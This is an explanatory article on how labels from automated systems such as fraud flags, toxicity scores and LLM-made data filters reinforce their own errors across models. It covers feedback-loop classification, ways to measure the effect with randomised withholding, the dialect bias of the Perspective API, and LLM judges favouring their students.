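# Self-reinforcing labels: how one AI system's judgments lock in errors in others

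## What model-made labels are, and when one reinforces itself

A model-made label is a judgment that a computer program attaches to a person, an account or an item such as a payment or a post. It can be a score (fraud risk 73 out of 100), a flag (suspected fraud), a category (high risk of dropping out of school) or a place on a list of businesses to refuse. Banks, payment companies, schools, welfare offices and online platforms issue these labels in very large numbers, and other programs then act on them or learn from them. A label is self-reinforcing when issuing it once makes a model more likely to issue it again, even though the underlying facts have not changed. If such a label is wrong, it can persist after the evidence that produced it is gone.

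### Scores, flags and ground truth

Most of these programs are statistical models. To train one, engineers collect past cases, each with some known facts (the features) and the eventual answer, and let the program adjust its internal numbers until its guesses fit the answers. It can then guess the answer for a new case from the facts alone. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's talk on fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, describes a typical example. The model predicts whether a cardholder will later dispute a payment as fraudulent. Its features include whether the buyer's internet address and the card come from the same country, and how many times the card has failed in the past day.

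The model outputs its guess as a score. Somebody then picks a threshold, 50 in Manapat's example, and every payment that scores above it is flagged and blocked. Similarly, from 2012 to 2023, the Wisconsin education department's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the pupil's probability of graduating on time and to assign a category of low, moderate or high risk. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores.

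Ground truth is the fact a label is meant to record, established independently of the label. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) treats the lack of ground truth at decision time as the basic difficulty. A lender, for example, has to decide before anyone knows whether the borrower will repay. Card fraud is discovered late, when a cardholder reads a statement and complains, so Manapat's team left about 60 days between its newest training data and the present. Even then, a dispute is an imperfect sign of fraud, since people sometimes dispute purchases they did make.

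A false positive is a label that marks a risk or fault where there is none. In Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer says the company's fraud system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. That is a good rate, but it still means a million blocked payments for every billion legitimate ones. False positives can also do far more harm than blocking a purchase. Baumann's examples include a Dutch fraud-detection system for childcare benefits, which led to wrongful accusations against low-income and minority families, and Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which miscalculated overpayments and pursued people for the money.

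Machine-learning engineers often use "label" more narrowly, to mean the recorded answer attached to a training example. A label in the wider sense used here can become a label in this narrow sense, and some of the trouble starts when it does.

### One false flag, four routes

Joan Petrie, an invented shop owner, sells restored sewing machines online. In March a magazine mentions her shop, and within a week she has forty orders from abroad, some on cards whose country does not match the buyer's internet address. Her payment firm's model flags her account because, in its data, that pattern comes mostly from shops run by thieves, though Petrie has done nothing wrong. If the model scored her again in April, when her orders were back to normal, the problem would probably end there. But it may continue, because by then the flag has spread to other systems.

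Petrie applies for a loan to buy stock. The lender's model uses the payment firm's risk score as a feature, so the payment firm's model is the upstream model and the lender's is the downstream one. The lender refuses the loan. Short of cash, Petrie ships late, customers dispute their payments, and the payment firm counts the disputes as new grounds for suspicion. The payment firm may not know that the lender reads its scores. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls systems that silently use another model's output "undeclared consumers". Such a system might, for instance, read the output from a log file. The paper is mainly concerned with maintenance, because a change to the upstream model, even an improvement, can damage a downstream system that nobody upstream knows about. In Petrie's case, if the payment firm doesn't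 know that the lender uses its score, it can't send the lender a correction.

Meanwhile, another company is building its own fraud detector and uses the payment firm's old flags as labels in its training data, so Petrie's shop is included as an example of fraud. The new model learns to associate the combination of heavy second-hand goods and foreign cards with fraud, and it flags her when she becomes a customer, along with similar dealers. The same can happen inside one firm. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites earlier work in which heavy reliance on a model's predictions raised its false positive rate once the model trained on cases it had already judged.

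A label can also prevent the evidence that would test it. The payment firm blocks Petrie's foreign orders, so it never learns whether cardholders would have disputed them. A month of undisputed foreign sales would have lowered her score, but the block prevents those sales. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data that contain outcomes only for the cases an earlier decision let through.

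Last, the firm closes her account and reports her. Card networks keep files of merchants whose accounts a payment processor has shut down, the best known being Mastercard's MATCH. Paystand's *High-Risk Merchant Lists and MATCH* warns that many companies refuse anyone who appears on one. Kount, a fraud-prevention vendor, tells merchants that an acquirer (the institution that handles card payments for a shop) must add the entry within five days of ending a contract over confirmed or suspected problems. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), an acquirer's search can return phonetic as well as exact matches, so a shop with a similar-sounding name may also appear. The rules also make the acquirer responsible for requesting removals, so Petrie depends on the firm that reported her to get her entry removed. When the next acquirer finds the entry and turns her away, she has a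 second adverse decision based entirely on the first.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these effects, most of which researchers had previously studied separately. The classification is based on the path a case takes through an automated decision. A person with real qualities enters, those qualities leave observable traces, a model makes a prediction from the traces, someone decides, an outcome follows, and the outcome may join the data for the next model. A feedback loop exists when the decision affects an earlier part of the path, and the loop's name depends on which part.

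| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in Pagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the model at all | Non-native speakers give up on voice assistants that misunderstand them, so later data come from native speakers |
| Individual | The person's real qualities | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The observable record, whatever the real qualities | A repaid loan raises a credit score, a default lowers it |
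| Model | The data that later models learn from | A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to |
| Outcome | The result itself, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

Two of Petrie's routes are model loops, because her case enters a training set as fraud and her blocked payments leave no outcome to learn from. The entry on the shared list is a feature loop, because it changes her record but not her honesty. If shop owners like her stop applying for card processing, that adds a sampling loop. The lender's refusal is harder to classify. It is a feature loop if it appears in her credit file, and an individual loop if it changes her real situation by leaving her unable to fill orders. Had the lender offered her a loan at a very high interest rate, the rate might have caused the default it was meant to cover. That would be an outcome loop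 and a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it is later judged against. Pagan and colleagues find that all five loops can also run at once in ordinary lending.

Their framework also distinguishes a feedback loop from what engineers call a series connection, in which one system's output becomes another's input but nothing returns to the first. The two are often confused. When the lender uses the fraud score, Petrie's error spreads to a second firm, which is already harmful. But this reinforces the error only if something, such as the late shipments and the disputes, gets back to the system that produced the score.

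The kind of loop also doesn't determine whether it does harm. In one of the paper's simulations, a recommender system starts out underestimating how much one group of users likes an item. Each click feeds into the users' records, which is a plain feature loop, and the bias disappears over 50,000 steps. The classification helps identify the channels through which a label might return, but finding out whether it does return, and how strongly, requires measurement.

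### An exact definition

Let y stand for the truth about a case, here whether the shop is honest or fraudulent at the moment the firm decides on the flag. Then

R(y) = P(flag next period | flag set now, truth y) − P(flag next period | flag withheld now, truth y)

where P means "the probability of". R compares two futures of the same kind of shop. In one, somebody sets the flag; in the other, somebody withholds it. "Set" and "withheld" mean interventions from outside, as if by the toss of a coin, and the firm's ordinary practice of flagging the shops that look suspicious does not qualify. A label is self-reinforcing when R is above zero. The harmful case is R(honest) above zero: an innocent shop is more likely to get a flag next month because it got one this month.

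Anyone using "flag next period" in practice needs to define it as either a flag from the same firm or a flag from any firm that handles the case. The choice can greatly change the result. For example, an entry on a shared list could lead to no further flags from the reporting firm, which has closed the account and no longer scores it, but make a flag from some other firm much more likely.

The definition separates a bad loop from three cases that look like it in a database. In the first, a flag persists because it is true. The shop keeps committing fraud, and a model that never saw last month's flag would still issue this month's. In the second, a flag is a one-off error, false in March and gone in April with no trace, so R(honest) is zero. In the third, a flag makes the next one less likely, so R is below zero. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model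 management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes medical models whose warnings prompt treatment. The treatment changes the outcome, and a model updated on the resulting data may underestimate the risk of some patients.

Some arithmetic shows what a positive R does to innocent people. Suppose that each month a model flags 2% of the honest shops that have no flag, and flags again 60% of those that do, and suppose that these are the true effects of setting and withholding. R is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. Start with 100,000 honest shops and no flags. After one month 2,000 carry a flag, after two months 3,160, after three about 3,830. The number stops rising when the flags that lapse balance the new ones, which happens at a share of

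0.02 / (1 − 0.58) = 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8%.

That is roughly 4,760 shops, compared with 2,000 for a model with no memory of its own flags. Anyone who tested the model on brand-new shops would measure a false positive rate of 2% and miss more than half the errors. The effect also steepens as the repeat rate rises. With the same 2% and a repeat rate of 92%, R is 0.90 and the share settles at 20%. Pagan and colleagues put more weight on whether a system settles, and where, than on whether its feedback is "positive". This case supports that emphasis, since the errors level off at a rate that nobody chose.

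### Measuring R

Comparing flagged shops with unflagged ones in last month's records does not work as a way to estimate R. Suppose instead that about 7.9% of honest shops sell goods that look like fraud. Each month, the model has a 60% chance of flagging each of these shops, regardless of earlier flags, and it never flags the others. About 4.8% of honest shops then carry a flag at any time. The next month, the model flags 60% of those shops again and 2% of the rest. These are exactly the numbers in the earlier example, but here R is zero for every shop, and deleting a flag would change nothing. Gower-Winter and Krempl make the general point that a classifier is meant to put different sorts of cases into different groups, so a later difference between the groups is weak evidence of the label's effect.

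The fix is to withhold some flags at random. Stripe adopted it for a different reason. Manapat recounts that the company trained a fraud model at the end of 2013, used it to block payments, and trained another the same way a year later. The second model was much worse. Fraudsters had adapted, but Manapat did not think that explained so large a drop. The old model had been blocking the most suspicious payments, so the new one's training data lacked those cases. Stripe's solution was to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked.

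Manapat uses made-up figures to show how much a firm can learn this way. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the threshold of 50 and are flagged. The firm lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of those 5,000 payments turn out to be fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate. Since the firm released one in twenty flagged payments, it can estimate that 20,000 of the 100,000 were legitimate. About 890,000 legitimate payments scored below the threshold, which puts the false positive rate at about 2.2%. In a refined version, the firm releases more of the flagged payments near the threshold, where it is least sure, and almost none of those with the highest scores.

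This gives the false positive rate but not R. To get R, the firm would have to follow the released and blocked cases into the next period and count the new flags in each group. But if the firm releases a payment and leaves the flag in the log, it withholds only the action, and any undeclared consumer of the log will still read the label. R(honest) also requires knowing who was honest in both groups, and the blocked group shows no outcomes, so somebody has to investigate a sample from each group without seeing the scores. Cases settled this way, with no model involved, are anchor data, and they cost money.

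How many cases would a firm need? Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a minimum for each group. They wrote it for outcomes such as default, but it serves equally well when the thing observed is next month's flag. If a and b are the two flag rates, the minimum at the usual 5% significance level is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

Distinguishing a rate of 60% from one of 2% takes 5 shops per group, though a test on only ten shops would be unreliable. Distinguishing 3% from 2% takes about 1,870 per group, and 2.1% from 2% about 154,000. These are minimums, since a study of that size would still miss the effect about half the time. The paper calls the settings that a given budget cannot resolve "regions of indistinguishability". It also applies the method to click data from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random. The full menswear data showed a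 tiny effect of position on clicks, and samples of 100,000 detected it in only 52% of runs. Even a careful firm could easily miss a weak loop that affects millions of people.

An older method, from *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014), tests for feedback without removing flags outright. The paper defines feedback as the difference between the prediction a model makes tomorrow and the one it would have made if it had published nothing today. R applies the same idea to a yes-or-no flag, with the truth held fixed. Wager and colleagues were concerned about a search engine whose classifier marks some results as "newsy". The engine promotes those results, people click on them more, and the extra clicks make them look newsier still. The test adds a little random noise to each published score and then checks whether tomorrow's scores follow the noise. The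 noise is unrelated to anything else, so tomorrow's scores can follow it only if the published scores affected them. Engineers don't need to know how the published scores had that effect, which matters a good deal when networks of classifiers feed one another, as at Google.

Wager and colleagues piloted the test on a classifier that was running inside a search engine and was about to be tied more closely to other predictive systems. They used half of about 100,000 historical records to fit the model and added artificial feedback to the other half, using half a dozen rules over five simulated periods. The method recovered the shape of the artificial effect reasonably well, even though the average effect was well within the classifier's ordinary noise. The pilot therefore showed that the test can find feedback of a realistic size, but it did not measure how much feedback the live search engine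 had.

The noise test has a further limit for flags, because a small nudge changes the decision only for cases near the threshold. Petrie, at 51, might lose her flag by chance and reveal something about its effect, but a shop at 95 would keep its flag. For data that arrive in a stream, *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning predictions in a checkerboard pattern and swapping the squares at intervals. This helps to separate changes the model causes from changes that would have happened anyway. In tests on synthetic and adapted data, the method gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs.

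A firm can also stop the model from affecting a group of people for a time, by scoring them in secret or not at all. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes such hold-out sets as effective and ethically awkward, especially when the stakes are high. In medicine, people in the hold-out set go without a warning that might help them. With fraud flags, being in the set can instead be a benefit, since an innocent shop gains from having its flag withheld, but the victims of real thieves who go undetected are harmed. Where nobody will permit an experiment, a natural one may work, such as a rule that deletes records after a fixed number of years regardless of conduct.

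### When the label is true

A label can reinforce itself even when it is correct. Suppose a shop really is a front for stolen cards. If it is flagged this month, it has a 95% chance of being flagged next month, compared with 70% if this month's flag is withheld from the model. R(fraudulent) is the difference, 0.25, so the correct label is reinforcing itself. In this case that isn't a problem, because it helps the system keep flagging a thief.

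Repeated flags can look like stronger evidence to other people than they are. A first flag is strong evidence in this example, because the model flags 70% of unflagged thieves and 2% of unflagged honest shops, a ratio of 35 to 1. It renews the flag for 95% of flagged thieves and 60% of flagged honest shops, a ratio of only about 1.6 to 1. A bank that counts six monthly flags in a row as six separate findings is mistaken, because the last five are weak evidence and depend on the first. The bank also cannot tell from the flags alone whether the first was sound.

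A correct flag can also become false. If the thief sells the business in June to an honest buyer who keeps the account, the flag is false from the day of the sale, and the repeat rate for honest shops then applies. The buyer has a 60% chance of being flagged in July, compared with 2% for someone who opens a new account.

A label can also become true because somebody issued it. Pagan and colleagues note that a decision system may end up in a state where people are at a disadvantage "solely because of an unlucky event in the past", even if the system measures them perfectly. After a year without credit or card payments, Petrie may be unable to deliver what she sells, and a model that then rates her a high risk to customers will be correct. So y has to be the truth before the first flag, because an audit that took y from the end of the year would count her among the shops the model had judged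 correctly.

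## Labels used to train another model

When another company trained its fraud detector on the payment firm's old flags, Joan Petrie's mistaken flag was one of the training examples. A lender that looks up her risk score can get a corrected one the next time it checks, but correcting the flag does not update the trained detector. Training has already adjusted the detector's parameters to fit her case along with thousands of others, and deleting her record afterwards does not change them.

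### How one model's labels reach another

Engineers train models on other models' labels because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. In pseudo-labelling, they train a model on a small set of cases that people have labelled, run it on a much larger unlabelled set, and train a new model on its guesses as though they were correct. In distillation, a smaller, cheaper model (the student) learns to reproduce the labels or examples that a large model (the teacher) produces. Language models also work as annotators, applying a scoring guide that somebody has written to hundreds of thousands of texts. As judges, they pick the better of two answers, and developers use the picks to rank or train other models. A reward model scores answers so that a language model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones.

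The training procedure measures the student's errors by comparing its answers with the teacher's labels, and adjusts the student to match those labels. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a student that always agrees with the teacher gets a perfect score, including on the cases the teacher got wrong.

Filters for training text add another step, because the student's labels decide what a third model trains on. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Hugging Face built one such filter for FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Meta's language model Llama 3 rated 460,000 of the pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. The team trained a small classifier on 410,000 of those ratings, ran it over the whole corpus, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3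 trillion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, puts the share of text removed at about 92%.

Penedo and colleagues tested the classifier against Llama 3's ratings of the remaining 50,000 pages, "treating Llama 3 annotations as ground-truth", and it reached an F1 score of 82%. (F1 combines the share of accepted pages that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving pages that were accepted.) The score measures agreement with Llama 3, so the test could not show whether Llama 3 was right.

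Benchmarks with their own answer keys provide independent evidence that the filter is useful. A test model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 57% on the science questions in ARC. One trained on FineWeb scored 33% and 46%. But a filter can raise average scores and still be wrong about particular kinds of writing.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found one such fault. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages crossed the threshold (the abstract gives 7%). If the rewrites did preserve the information, the classifier misjudged each of those pages once, either by rejecting the original or by accepting the rewrite.

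Part of the problem seems to come from the teacher, a language model. Master's students rated 100 pages using the same scoring guide as the model, with three students rating each page, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. These were pages whose scores had changed most in the rewriting, so the average difference can't be generalized to the web as a whole.

Other teams have copied the method. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic version, and *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a Portuguese one whose classifier learned to reproduce the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 test texts to choose the language model that would annotate its Romanian data. The team labelled 50 of these itself. The other 50 were translations from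 FineWeb-Edu, and the team kept the English classifier's scores for them as the right answers. Because that classifier was trained on Llama 3's labels, half of the answers used to choose the new annotator came indirectly from Llama 3.

### Random and systematic errors

How much of a teacher's error the student keeps depends largely on whether the error has a pattern. Suppose a teacher that detects toxic (rude or abusive) comments mislabels one in five harmless comments at random. The student is trained on 25 similar harmless comments and learns whichever label most of them carry. It learns the wrong label only if the teacher mislabelled 13 or more of the 25, which has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of happening, so the student ends up far more accurate than its teacher.

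Now suppose that the teacher marks every comment containing "he be driving" as toxic. The phrase is harmless. It uses the habitual "be", a standard feature of African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Of the 1,000 comments with this phrase in the training set, the teacher labelled 800, all as toxic. People labelled the other 200, all as harmless, without any model's involvement, so these are anchor data. Nothing in the student's training data shows who made each label. Collecting ten times as many comments would not help, because 80% would still be labelled toxic.

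The outcome depends on how the student turns that split into answers. A student that reproduces the frequencies in its data calls the phrase toxic 80% of the time. If it then replaces the old teacher, and people again supply 20% of the labels, the share of wrong labels in the next training set is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. After n generations it is 0.8ⁿ. A student that always gives the majority label calls the phrase toxic every time, so the next training set is again 80% wrong.

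| Generation of student | Error rate if it copies the frequencies | Error rate if it gives the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 64% | 100% |
| 3 | 51% | 100% |
| 5 | 33% | 100% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% |

When the error is systematic, the majority student, which did well with random errors, produces less accurate labels than the ones it learned from. It changes its answer only if most of the labels for that phrase are correct, so it stays wrong permanently with 49% anchor data and is right from the first generation with 51%.

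The frequency student improves only if the old teacher stops labelling. If every generation gets 80% of its labels from the original teacher, as might happen when several firms buy labels from one supplier, the error stays at 80%. The anchor data must also include the phrase, because a firm could have people label 20% of all comments and still have no human labels for "he be driving".

### Experiments with repeated training

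*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyzes a general version of this problem. In its example, some users of a website tag photos by hand and others accept a model's tags, and the developer then retrains the model on all the photos. Suppose the photos show women in health care, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. The model is most accurate if it tags everyone as a nurse, which is correct for 67% of the photos. If it tags as many new photos as there were old ones, the share of photos tagged "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that tags photos "nurse" only two-thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%, but just 56% of its tags are correct.

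Their theorem puts a limit on the drift. In each round people label m new examples and the model labels k. Let δ be the largest gap between how often a model gives some label and how often that label occurs in the model's own training data. Then the model's average bias never moves further from the human data than

(m + k)/m × δ,

however many rounds there are. If the model supplies 80% of the new labels the multiplier is 5, and if it supplies half the multiplier is 2.

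The theorem requires that the first model trains on clean human labels, that new human labels keep arriving and that δ doesn't grow with the data set. It therefore doesn't cover a chain that starts with a bad teacher, like the one in the table. It also assumes that the labels don't change the world being photographed. A retraining theorem by Moritz Hardt and colleagues drops that assumption.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea on three tasks. The first used pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. The share of pictures the model labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of each round's new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. Accuracy rose by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively over the same rounds because the data set was growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the shift toward dogs.

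Gender bias grew in the second task, which used photos of activities such as cooking. In categories where about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rose to 97% when most labels were model-made and 95% when half were. In activities with a male majority, the models increasingly predicted "male".

In the third, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences and then trained on its own completions. One version sampled its words at random, roughly in proportion to their probabilities, and the other searched for the most probable wording. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with the search. The search version exceeded the theoretical limit, which the researchers attribute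 to there being no guarantee that its outputs match the training data. These results fit the worked example, in which the model that always chose the most likely answer amplified its own quirk while the sampler stayed nearly stable.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (FAccT 2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot trained chains of image classifiers, each learning from its predecessor's labels, with no fresh human labels. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations, and the gaps in treatment between groups widened. On a set of faces, where the task was to predict gender, accuracy started at only 57% and reached chance level within ten generations. Mixing in an equal amount of original data greatly reduced the damage. Some of the losses came from defects in the generative model that produced the images, and in one celebrity data set these defects ruined the classifier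 almost immediately.

The study's most useful result for an auditor is that the usual in-house test did not detect that the classifiers were getting worse. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier this way, against the labels its predecessor had supplied, accuracy was close to 100% and a standard measure of unfairness was close to zero.

The paper also covers model collapse, a related failure in models that generate data. If each generator trains only on the output of the one before, rare kinds of example disappear and the output drifts toward a few common forms. One chain of digit generators eventually produced shapes that looked like an 8, or like all the digits on top of one another. In the celebrity faces, the minority group vanished. Original data slowed the decline here too.

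### The Perspective API

Most users of the Perspective API, unlike the designers of the experiments, didn't know they were building a loop. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched this free service in 2017. Users sent it a comment and got back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and other publishers used it in their comment sections.

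*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 18 critiqued it, 83 compared it with other systems, and 50 used it to measure online discussion. Another 29 used its scores to remove text from language models' training data, and 61 used them to evaluate language models. Researchers also used the scores as training labels for other classifiers, so the same system influenced both the training and the evaluation of models.

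Suppose Perspective wrongly marks a harmless dialect phrase as toxic. A developer who filters training data with Perspective removes sentences containing the phrase, so the data contains few examples of its ordinary use. When the developer tests the resulting language model with Perspective, the model would be penalized for using the phrase but not for avoiding it. A classifier trained on Perspective's scores would learn the same mistake, and a benchmark labelled by Perspective would count that mistake as correct. Hartmann and colleagues argue that errors introduced in training were then confirmed in evaluation.

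Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this argument about how the parts fit together rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers. They did not measure how much error passed from the filter to the model to the grade. They also point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be as bad or worse.

There is good evidence that the labels were unstable. *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of about 100,000 sentences for testing whether language models produce abusive text, came with Perspective scores from before September 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same sentences with Perspective in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports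 a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, which Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but the paper's own counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

The sentences had not changed, so unless standards of rudeness shifted a great deal in two and a half years, one version of Perspective was wrong about each of those prompts, though the rescoring can't show which. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update, and the updates did not correct models that others had already trained on the 2020 scores.

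Rankings also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored 37 language models on HELM, a widely used benchmark from Stanford. Thirteen models had a different share of toxic outputs, which caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although the model itself had not changed. The least toxic models hardly moved.

Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will run until December 31, 2026, and that users who need to switch won't get direct help. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 data sets so that researchers can still study Perspective. The shutdown won't remove what other models have learned. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions and shares Perspective's idea of toxicity. Taori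 and Hashimoto used Detoxify to measure toxicity in their GPT-2 experiment, with sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

### Whose speech the labels got wrong

Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that Perspective too often flagged African American English, posts by and about LGBTQ people, and slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Studies also found that Perspective labelled replies opposing hate speech as hateful, while missing much actual hate against marginalised groups. It rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Since Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were or how they worked, outsiders can measure these differences but can't trace them to a cause.

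The problem extends beyond Perspective. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters on web texts that a classifier had sorted into African American Language and mainstream white English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. The paper also estimated that this language makes up 0.03% of documents in the training corpus FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, about one-thirtieth as much.

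Both figures need some care. FineWeb-Edu is meant to contain educational writing, so a lack of everyday speech is partly intended. The counts also depend on another model's labels, which were poor. Native speakers who checked a sample from the corpus C4 found features of African American Language in only 45% of the texts in the classifier's lowest confidence band and 23% of those in its highest. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The comparison between filters is stronger evidence than the percentages, but it relies on the same classifier. In a separate test, most filters treated transcripts of real conversations better than tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are rare online.

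Reward models, which are used at a later stage, are also less accurate on the same dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers, then on the same pairs after software had converted them to African American Language. The models picked the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often on average in the converted version, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also gave mainstream wording higher scores than the converted wording.

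Results were mixed on 2,365 human-written pairs, with only 6 of the 17 models scoring the mainstream version higher. Some of the effect may therefore come from awkward machine conversion. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) links the two stages, attributing models' poor grasp of the dialect to the filtering of their training text. That is plausible, but Deas and colleagues studied the filters, while Mire and colleagues studied the reward models. Testing the link would require training otherwise identical models with and without the filter.

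### Judges that favour their own students

A language model can also pick up the style of its teacher, the model whose answers it was trained on, and then score well because the judge favors that style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3) each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, and the three teachers then judged these students against one another.

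The leakage score measures how much two judges favor their own students. For example, if GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess across the two judges, each rating its own student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with one small model and 27.9% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero.

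The measure compares judges with each other and not with people, so a score near zero could mean either that neither judge favours its student or that both have the same preferences and favour the same students. Even unanimous agreement among similar judges could therefore reflect a shared bias.

The score was lower when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. It fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the teacher, and to 2.8% when the judge came from a different series in the same family. The score rose with the share of the student's training data that came from the teacher, and Li and colleagues found no share small enough to be safe. The training method also affected the score, which was 5.2% for students that learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of copying its answers.

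The judges could not reliably recognise their students' writing, so asking them to disregard it is unlikely to help. In a separate experiment, having another model strip out the style of the answers lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues also tested several corrections on answers that people had already compared. Telling the judge about the problem did not help. The best method used a held-out set to adjust the judge's scores, which cut the imbalance in the judge's errors from 17.8 to 7.3 points but left some of the bias in place.

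### When a student corrects its teacher

Training on flawed labels doesn't always reproduce the flaws. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. When they changed the training to let GPT-4 keep confident answers that contradicted the labels, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far above the model that produced the labels. The method worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

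This can happen when the student already has most of the relevant knowledge and the labels mainly specify the task. The teacher's mistakes then conflict with what the student has learned elsewhere. A large language model that has seen "he be driving" in thousands of ordinary conversations might well reject the teacher's "toxic" label. But if a filter with the same fault has removed those conversations from its training data, the student has much less data to counter the teacher's mistakes. The two findings are compatible, and a developer hoping for the better result should check what the filter removed.

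A verifier, meaning a check that doesn't rely on the teacher's judgment, is a more dependable way to keep the teacher's errors out of the student's training data. Suppose a teacher writes solutions to programming problems and only 30% of them work. Tests accept 99% of the working solutions and 1% of the broken ones. Of every 1,000 solutions, 297 good ones and 7 bad ones pass, so the student trains on data that are almost 98% correct. This teacher has to write more solutions than a more accurate one would to produce the same amount of data, but the data are hardly less accurate.

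The benefit depends on the verifier making different mistakes from the teacher. If another toxicity model trained on the same labels checks the label for "he be driving", it will approve the wrong label nearly every time. Programs have tests and formal proofs have proof checkers, but no comparable tool exists for toxicity or educational value, so people, including some who speak the dialect, have to check those labels.

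## Labels that prevent the evidence against them from being collected

Anyone who doubts that a comment is toxic can read it, but nobody can check whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan, because the loan was never made. This problem is called selective labels, and Joan Petrie's payment firm had it too when it blocked her foreign orders. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court.

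Outcomes can be missing for most of the data. In a set of 390,644 applications to the lending platform LendingClub from 2012, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 337,277 refusals, or 86%. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives hiring as another example, since an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. Medical researchers have known a closely related problem as verification bias since the 1980s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors confirm a disease only in patients they choose to send for the definitive test, which distorts estimates of how accurate a cheaper test is.

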